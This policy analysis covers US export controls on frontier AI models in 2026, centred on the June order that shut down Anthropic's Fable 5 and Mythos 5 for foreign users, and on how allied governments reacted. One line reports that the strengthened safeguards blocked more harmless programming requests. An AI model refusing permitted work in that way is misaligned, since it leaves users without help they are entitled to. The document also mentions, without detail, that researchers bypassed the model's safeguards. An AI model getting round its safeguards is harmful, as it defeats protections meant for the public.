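The department received 78 applications by July 2026. Officials said this exceeded expectations, but GPPi cites former Commerce officials who had expected far more. On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). One, led by the software company Salesforce, offers AI agents that run on its own and other firms' models. A second phase opened on 30 November for companies that want help with a single deal and have no full package to sell.

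Sixteen months after the order, the programme had a catalogue. A listing does not commit foreign buyers to anything, and later sales will not show whether the programme worked, because some would have happened without it. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, which is some evidence for their point.

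Allies have reasons both to use the programme and to avoid it. GPPi notes that European firms such as Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens showed interest, because joining a consortium could help them sell abroad. But it warns that Washington could make access to restricted chips or models depend on buying American products for everything else. The programme's officials have not announced such a condition. The idea is plausible mainly because the same government restricted models in June and was selling them in November. A country that bought a full package would also depend on one government for its chips, cloud and models, and could lose all three in the same dispute.

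### The chip rule of November 2026

On the day it named the consortia, the Commerce Department published its long-promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad because they cannot import the chips. Data centres anywhere now need a licence for their advanced chips if they will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s.

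The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Thailand is an American ally under a 1954 defence pact, and Thailand and Malaysia had signed their trade agreements only a year earlier. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments, so an American cloud company can fill a data centre outside Bangkok without a licence, while a Thai company has to apply for one.

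For most allies the new rule is much milder than the old one. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India no longer face any national limit on chips. But the commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. An ally's rank, which was published under Biden's rule, now depends on whether those three officials are satisfied with its policing.

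## The order of June 2026 that barred foreign users

Chip rules control the machines that run AI, but in the spring of 2026 the dispute moved to finished models, and the first restriction came from a model's own developer. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Rather than sell the model to the public, it gave access to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a tool as good. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists early finds including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

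### Who got Mythos Preview

Published counts of Glasswing's partners range from about 50 to about 200, mostly because they refer to different dates. Eleven organisations, all based in the United States, joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got the model, bringing the total to roughly 50.

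In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes the company's denial. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, for a total of about 200, though each new partner had to meet security requirements before using the model.

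The newcomers came from more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but the company did not publish how many were foreign. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* names NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the partners. Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model.

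EU bodies waited almost eight weeks for an offer of access to Mythos. Anthropic told the European Commission at the end of May that ENISA could have access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). By then, 30 members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission to demand access, and Anthropic had turned down an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. During the wait, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, IAPP reported.

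The EU waited much longer to use the model. It first had to set up a secure way to handle the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and the two sides negotiated the terms for months. ENISA began testing only in September, five months after the launch, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The June order added to the delay, but the EU had already waited two months by then.

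Allies did gain something from the American head start, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a German office gets the repair too. The Europeans who lost most were probably those who run software that no Glasswing partner maintains, such as the control system of a regional power company.

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, was among the 150 newcomers but lost its access within days. US officials objected to what they saw as its ties to China, and the White House asked Anthropic to cut the company off, which Anthropic did at once. Tom's Hardware puts SK Telecom's 2024 revenue from China at about $1.9 million, which is tiny for a firm of its size. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that the company denied any such ties, though its parent group has large business interests in China. The White House maintains that it threatened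 Anthropic with export controls over SK Telecom. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person close to Anthropic says Anthropic acted without any such threat.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced the new partners, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. Under a voluntary framework that federal agencies still had to write, developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, made sure the order avoided a licensing regime because he thought licensing would let the largest companies capture their regulators.

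Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. It maintains that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that his researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Bessent was leading the administration's work on Mythos because of the danger cyber-attacks posed to banks. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other developers', according to Fortune (2026). Senior officials held an emergency meeting and tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He took the call after about 75 minutes, and three calls followed, according to Digital Today, citing a reconstruction by Politico.

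Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true, since officials could have argued for hours without sharing their evidence. Anthropic kept the models running until the order came.

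At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence for any transfer of either model abroad or to a foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models. By about 10 p.m., nobody could use Fable 5.

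### How the order ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and the two sides talked daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners. He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also dropped it for Anthropic's foreign staff, but did not mention Fable 5.

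On 30 June he ended the requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

As concessions, Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards, which meant blocking more harmless programming requests, and made several promises to the US government. It promised earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, staff to work alongside government testers, and a share of its computing power for government research. Anthropic made no comparable promise to any allied government in that announcement. American testers would therefore be familiar with the next model before most of their allied counterparts saw it.

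### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the partial lifting, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models as a limited preview. The government had approved each of the about 20 companies that got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had shown the models to officials for a month and expected to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to vet individual customers. AFP reported in Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) that the preview was open only to the United States.

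OpenAI described the preview more mildly, as its response to a government request. Fortune (2026) noted that the company called its situation voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. The public release followed on 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

Allied customers therefore got GPT-5.6 thirteen days after the first American companies, as did almost all other American customers. The delay did little harm by itself. But because OpenAI had agreed to a request, foreign customers such as Dutch or Japanese banks had no order to challenge and no published test to try to meet.

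### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an is-informed letter, so the licence requirement took effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter either. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said their formal approval is not needed for is-informed letters, according to S&P Global (2026).

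Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of Commerce's own regulations covers military-intelligence users. Both provisions give Commerce power over exports, so the order was lawful only if using a model from abroad, or as a foreigner in the United States, counts as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been controlling: the weights, the replies, or any use of the running model.

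The model's weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic keeps them on its own servers, so controlling them would not have affected ordinary customers. It would mainly have covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

The models' replies are a possible second basis for the order. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something, and a reply that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick placed the licence requirement on the two models themselves, without naming any controlled item that their replies would help to make. Most of the replies he stopped would have been about other things, such as spreadsheets and school essays.

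Interpreting the order as a control on any use of the running model comes closest to what Lutnick wrote, but it is also the hardest interpretation to defend. It contradicts BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Companies across the industry had relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when the letter went out, according to Mayer Brown. BIS had also said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

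The government's best counter-argument is that some of a model's ability can leave the country through its replies. In distillation, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary programs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version, with great effort, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the finished version as a deemed export. The comparison is good but not conclusive, because distillation can be automated on a large scale.

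In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, but the bill had not become law by June. Mayer Brown's lawyers infer from the bill that Commerce did not already have that power. A defender of the order could reply that legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with programmers in Canada, sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access, so the court did not rule on the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one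 of the law firm's own lawyers, who said that companies building on American AI still faced the threat of "arbitrary disruption".

As a result, no judge ruled on whether remote use is an export. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The three old opinions no longer give allies much protection, because the department has shown that it will act against those opinions.

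### The government's case

Some of the best support for the order came from Anthropic's own statements and actions. In April the company had kept Mythos Preview off the market because it thought attackers could do severe damage with the model. On 2 June it wrote that releasing these abilities to everyone would require very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it put Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, on general sale, relying on new safeguards to block the dangerous abilities. An official who had read both announcements had good reason to take a report of weak safeguards seriously.

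The report was also credible because it came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and so stood to lose money if the government shut the model down. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon". If he was right, waiting was risky, because the government could switch a model back on after a few weeks but could not undo an attack on a payment system. An official told Axios on the day of the order that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

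Officials also say they tried persuasion first. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, they spent around 24 hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Sacks claimed that Amodei had dismissed the problem as minor and refused to fix it. In this account, the administration used export controls because Anthropic would not act voluntarily and there was no other quick way to stop it.

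Officials also feared that Chinese users would reach the model or copy it by distillation, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Semafor added that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the bypass. Fortune (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained where this suspicion came from. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, which is hard to reconcile with the SK Telecom affair unless the spokesperson meant only the talks about the order. Anthropic bars customers in China, so the government's fear was about people who evade that ban. Requiring a licence for every Canadian and Norwegian was a very broad way to catch them.

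### The case against the order

Anthropic disputed the facts, writing on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence and that the weaknesses the model had found were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. After two weeks of tests, it reported that several weaker models, including an OpenAI model and a Chinese open-weight one, could do everything described in Amazon's report. It added that no developer could make safeguards perfect, and that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

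Anthropic objected that Lutnick had acted without a published standard or a clear process. It did not oppose government control as such. Amodei had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after outside assessment, with protection against favouritism.

Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and was not "based on a phone call". He named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses models. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's original and strengthened safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view correctly, the government's experts were less alarmed than its officials, at least by the end of June.

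On 14 June nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the restrictions. By 16 June the group had grown to more than 100, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that security teams used several other models for the same work every day, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. On this view, the order took a tool away from defenders while barely slowing attackers.

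The letter's argument is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In the British and American government tests of July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was far worse than the leading closed models at building exploits. Because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, the result supports restricting Mythos 5 more than Fable 5. The harm to defenders may have been smaller than the signatories feared, since Anthropic's other models stayed online and the outage lasted only 18 days. Many signatories depended on such tools for their work, so they had an interest in getting them back.

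Others doubted the government's motives. Anthropic and the Pentagon had been in dispute since before the spring, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials had acted out of concern for safety or to hurt a company they disliked. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government planned no similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, although Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about all of them. The suspicion was reasonable in mid-June but became weaker on 26 June, when OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, had to limit its own release.

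The timing was also awkward for the administration, which had chosen voluntary reviews and ruled out mandatory licences ten days earlier (Transformer, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted procedure for testing models and of proportionate remedies. That seems a fairer criticism than the claim that there was no danger. Officials could not quickly check a technical warning about a product that hundreds of millions of people could already use, and their legal tool was designed for shipments of goods.

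### Whether allies were the target

Transformer also argued that the government wanted to stop Fable 5's release to everyone, Americans included, and used export controls because they were available. On this view, the order affected allies by accident. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether, but export law only let them ban transfers to foreigners. Nobody in the administration is on record complaining about an allied government's use of the model.

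The way Commerce made the decision fits this view. The State Department, which would normally have warned about the effect on allies, did not have to approve the letter. Four days later, Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) noted that the order also undercut the administration's own programme for selling American AI abroad. Officials who had planned to shut out allies would probably have prepared an answer to that objection.

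But accident does not explain the whole order. The White House had made Anthropic cut off a South Korean company only days earlier, so some officials already saw partners in allied countries as a security risk. Lutnick also included Mythos 5, which the public could not use and which he could have left out if he had cared only about the public release. He most likely feared that the same bypass would work on both models, but a worry about foreign partners would have led him to the same decision.

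The letter of 26 June is better evidence of what officials wanted, because they had two weeks to write it. They could have put the British testers, ENISA or a Danish power company on the list, but the partners they approved were American institutions. OpenAI's preview that day was also for the United States only. Most American companies were still waiting too, and the preference for Americans ended four days later, when Lutnick lifted the requirement for everyone. Officials probably overlooked allied governments on 12 June and deliberately placed them behind American institutions on 26 June.

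When the other G7 leaders met Trump in Evian the week after the order, both models were still off, and officials had not said when foreign customers would get them back.

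## How allied governments answered in June 2026

The European Commission and Canada's prime minister responded on Sunday 14 June, two days after the order and a day before the Evian summit opened. The Commission's technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that the Commission was still working out the consequences for European users.

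The next day Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She had said almost the same thing in January 2025, when the Biden administration capped chip exports to 17 EU members. According to AFP's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026), she also called for the "swift adoption" of laws that the Commission had proposed earlier in June, before the order. These laws would favour European firms in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI.

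On his way to the summit, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told reporters in Ireland that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He said the mistake would be to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin he added that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada could diversify by itself, but it depended on Washington for unhindered access to American models. About a week before the order, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies.

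### Britain's request and the refusal

Keir Starmer's government spent that weekend asking the White House to restore British access, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Many reports say Washington told Britain its request had "zero chance". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* traces the phrase to an anonymous source in the Telegraph, so it may not be what British officials were told. City AM also reported that American officials thought any reversal was more likely to apply worldwide than to one country. Those officials were mostly right, although a list of American institutions got Mythos 5 back four days before everyone else.

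Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a New York Post quote from an unnamed official, who said that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because the purpose was to protect American technology. That reasoning makes more sense if officials mainly feared that foreigners would copy or leak the model than if they feared its weak safeguards. The order left Americans free to use both models, and a criminal in the United States could have used the same bypass. The reasoning is also hard to apply to the British AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and could have continued testing them.

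### France

France objected and also announced purchases. On 16 June the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said France would adopt an AI model built on Mistral's technology. He said the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would also replace the American data-analysis firm Palantir with a French company, ChapsVision. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that he said this was because France could not depend only on the goodwill of certain partners. An intelligence service rarely picks a new software supplier in four days, so officials had probably prepared the change before the order, which gave Lecornu a good moment to announce it.

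That day the economy minister, Roland Lescure, told the National Assembly that the order had come as a thunderclap. He also said it might be a case of the *arroseur arrosé*, the prankster soaked with his own hose, because American companies had lost the models too. He expected Washington to adjust the decision within days, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*.

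Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's party, asked how the French would feel if their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Trump. He recalled de Gaulle's pursuit of a French bomb and urged a similar effort for AI. Lescure agreed with the comparison and mentioned an extra €650 million in public money for research, infrastructure and companies (Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*). The comparison works better as a warning about dependence than as a plan, because a small nuclear force can deter a much larger one, while a company choosing an AI model will compare the French one directly with the best American one.

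### Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said at the summit that Europe needed to catch up on technology, according to Rose (2026), in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*. That was criticism of Europe more than of Washington. Harsher German comments came from people who did not speak for the government. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the order showed that the US government saw Europe as an enemy. Clemens Fuest, the head of the ifo economic research institute, called it evidence of Europe's vulnerability. DW cites his figures that the United States controls 75 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15 per cent and Europe less than 5 per cent.

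In the Netherlands, too, the remarks that foreign newspapers picked up came from party politicians who weren't speaking for the government. Bart Groothuis, a liberal member of the European Parliament, described an American "nobody but us" mentality and warned that Europe needed its own models or would "face digital colonization" (Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders also called for European AI.

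Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, attended the AI lunch at the summit. Kim, writing for a Korean outlet, named France, Britain, Canada and Belgium among the governments that had objected or voiced concern, but not Japan or South Korea. South Korea had more reason to complain than most, because the White House had already had SK Telecom cut off. Its government may have preferred to raise the matter privately, as Britain did.

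### The same lesson across the French and Dutch parties

French politicians from the far left to the far right drew the same conclusion. Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's centrist party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). Jordan Bardella, of the far-right National Rally, joined the calls for European AI. On the far left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon promised not to let France become a digital colony of the United States, an image the Dutch liberal Groothuis had also used.

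French candidates had good reason to speak up before the 2027 presidential election, and it is easy to call for sovereignty before having to fund it. Still, such broad agreement makes it less likely that the next French president will cancel the country's AI programmes. A few people elsewhere disagreed, including Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, who argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because of their security risks.

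### The lunch at Evian

The wars in Iran and Ukraine took up most of the G7 summit, which ran from 15 to 17 June. The leaders turned to AI on the last day, at a working lunch of more than two hours with about a dozen company heads. Trump brought his treasury, commerce and state secretaries. Macron had invited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who head the three leading American laboratories, along with an AI company from every other G7 country.

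Accounts differ on how directly anyone challenged Trump. Macron told reporters that he had forcefully urged Washington not to keep the best AI to itself. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, was at the lunch and said the suspension "wasn't addressed head-on". He said the discussion was about how countries' supply chains depend on one another, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because leaders and officials had been discussing access privately since Monday. Trump called the lunch a great meeting and said his administration's talks with Anthropic were "going fine".

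Macron was sharper in front of reporters. He called it a "good thing" that American officials now recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington kept switching off access, and said France would spend more on its own industry in case cooperation broke down (Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026)). The same day, he said he had "always trusted President Trump" (Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026)). Leaders say such things when they host summits, so his promise to spend more on French AI is a better guide to what he expected.

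### The "trusted partners" proposal

At Monday's opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with American officials, mainly the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Their idea was to let chosen "trusted partners", a phrase from Trump's executive order of 2 June, use the restricted models for cyber-defence. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies (The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*).

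The choice between countries and companies as trusted partners would determine who controlled access. If France became a trusted partner, its government could decide which agencies and firms needed the model. If Washington chose individual organisations, a French hospital or power company would need American approval, and Washington could drop it without a dispute with Paris. The second arrangement is closer to Project Glasswing, which had just lost SK Telecom in that way.

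The White House did not commit to either arrangement. It said it had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to dealing with the security concerns. Officials were refusing to exempt any whole country while Lutnick discussed a list. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that he still expected progress in the coming weeks. The first list came out nine days later, and the partners on it were American.

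### What the leaders signed

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements in Evian, none of them mainly about AI. Their commitments on frontier models take up one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing AI's opportunities and risks, and asked the group's cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate". They also encouraged their cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other, but wrote nothing about access to models.

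The same statement calls on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but this comes in a passage about energy and fertiliser and probably doesn't apply to AI. Trump agreed to the statement five days after his commerce secretary had restricted Fable 5. South Korea, Egypt and Kenya also supported it.

Since Trump had to agree to every word, the text is a poor guide to what the other six leaders wanted. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that they were "quite annoyed and upset". At his closing press conference, Macron described a looser agreement to build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies. The platform would set common standards for frontier models and share security information, and ministers were to finish the work in September (Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). It would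 help governments agree on which models are dangerous, but would not oblige any of them to share a model.

### What Amodei and Hassabis asked for

Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". He asked for cooperation on "structured access" to frontier models, meaning access for approved users under agreed conditions, and for trade in chips and components that excluded China. He also wanted democracies to work together against AI-enabled cyber-attacks and bioterrorism. He and Hassabis both wanted the United States to lead, according to anonymous accounts given to CNBC and relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Hassabis called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

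Amodei was therefore asking allies to follow a government that had shut down his products five days earlier. He needed its permission to sell them again, and customers abroad would feel safer if their own governments had a role in the arrangement. Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. This is consistent with his remarks in Dublin, because a country can accept American leadership and still pay for an alternative.

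Mensch was wary, telling Politico that setting and enforcing the standards was a way to become "unassailable" in other countries. His company would gain most from European distrust, but his warning also applies to governments, because if American officials decide which tests a model has to pass, they can also decide when a European model fails.

Altman proposed an international forum that would set testing standards and publish impartial analysis of risks. He also wanted every country present to have cyber-defence tools, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei tells G7 to ‘resist temptation to splinter’ over AI*. Heads of state repeatedly told him in meetings that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. He said at the lunch that OpenAI was an American company and would be "governed by the laws of the United States", though it respected the sovereignty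 of the other democracies. Nine days later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to American customers at the US government's request, which showed that Altman's description was accurate and that allied leaders could not rely on him to promise supply.

### Brussels, Washington and ENISA

The European Commission softened its tone during the week. Regnier had complained of discrimination on Sunday. At Wednesday's lunch the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and argued that both sides would gain if the EU used the best models. She pointed out that Europe and America already used each other's technology and had interconnected financial systems. Politico concluded that the EU was avoiding a fuss. The Commission also wanted Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

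By 25 June the Commission had held talks on access with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) noted that the EU now had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off rather than the company that made it. This situation lasted about two weeks. After Lutnick lifted the requirement on 30 June, the Commission said it would "intensify" its talks with Anthropic.

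The same article reported that the order had cut ENISA off from Mythos, but ENISA had never had access to it. Anthropic had invited the agency to use the model after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, and an ENISA official said in early June that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch. Another source at ENISA told Agence Europe that the offer itself was not yet confirmed. On 1 July the Commission said that the invitation had not yet led to "effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

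The Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 on 10 September, 104 days after the San Francisco meeting (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). The order was in force for 18 of those days. It may have delayed access by longer than that, because negotiators had to allow for another order, but it would be an exaggeration to blame Washington for the whole wait.

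### Measuring the effect on trust

Opinion polls are weak evidence of how the order affected allied trust. To measure the effect, a pollster would need to ask the same question in the same country just before 12 June and again soon afterwards. The question would also need to be about the supply people expect, whereas the survey in Euronews was about their wishes. Even then, two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about four percentage points by chance.

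Other disputes would also affect the answers. On 15 June, three days after the order, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine over France's digital tax, so a French poll later that month would have measured reactions to both disputes. *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, lists earlier ones. Over the previous 18 months Trump had started a global trade war and threatened to annex Greenland and leave NATO. He had also threatened to stop supplying weapons to Ukraine unless European allies helped to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

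Comparing countries could separate some of these causes, because the order treated all allies alike, while Greenland matters most to Denmark and the wine tariff to France. If distrust of American technology had risen as much in Japan as in France in late June, the order would be a likely cause. If it had risen only in France, the tariff threat would be a better explanation.

Britain, France and the Commission all asked for the models back within a week, so none of them had given up on American AI. Tom's Hardware judged that allies' trust in access to American models was "gone", which is too strong. Lescure expected Washington to adjust the order within days, and Macron expected progress within weeks. Supply did resume, but the governments no longer assumed that nobody would interrupt it.

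Much of the distrust predated the order. In early June, before Fable 5 came out, the Commission published its sovereignty proposals and Canada published its plan for middle powers. Zach Meyers, of the Brussels think tank CERRE, described a "general anxiety" in Europe about relying on others for strategic infrastructure. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) says the order accelerated a concern already present in the G7, whose members intend to pursue both independence and cooperation.

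Businesses also looked for alternatives. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI scientist at the Canadian developer Cohere, said that foreign interest in her company had grown since the order, though she had a commercial interest in saying so. Alex Stamos, a security executive at the American company Corridor, said firms were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from outside the United States. American firms were doing this too, so some of the hedging was a response to the outage itself, not to how Washington treats allies.

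### The "kill switch" argument

Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was more than willing to use it. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

The 12 June order, which led to an 18-day outage, showed that Washington could cut off allies' access to the models. It is less clear whether Washington would use that power against allies, since the order also cut off Americans and came with no demands on foreign governments. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described repeated reversals in American policy, which customers could read as a sign either that Washington corrects its mistakes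 or that its policy is unpredictable.

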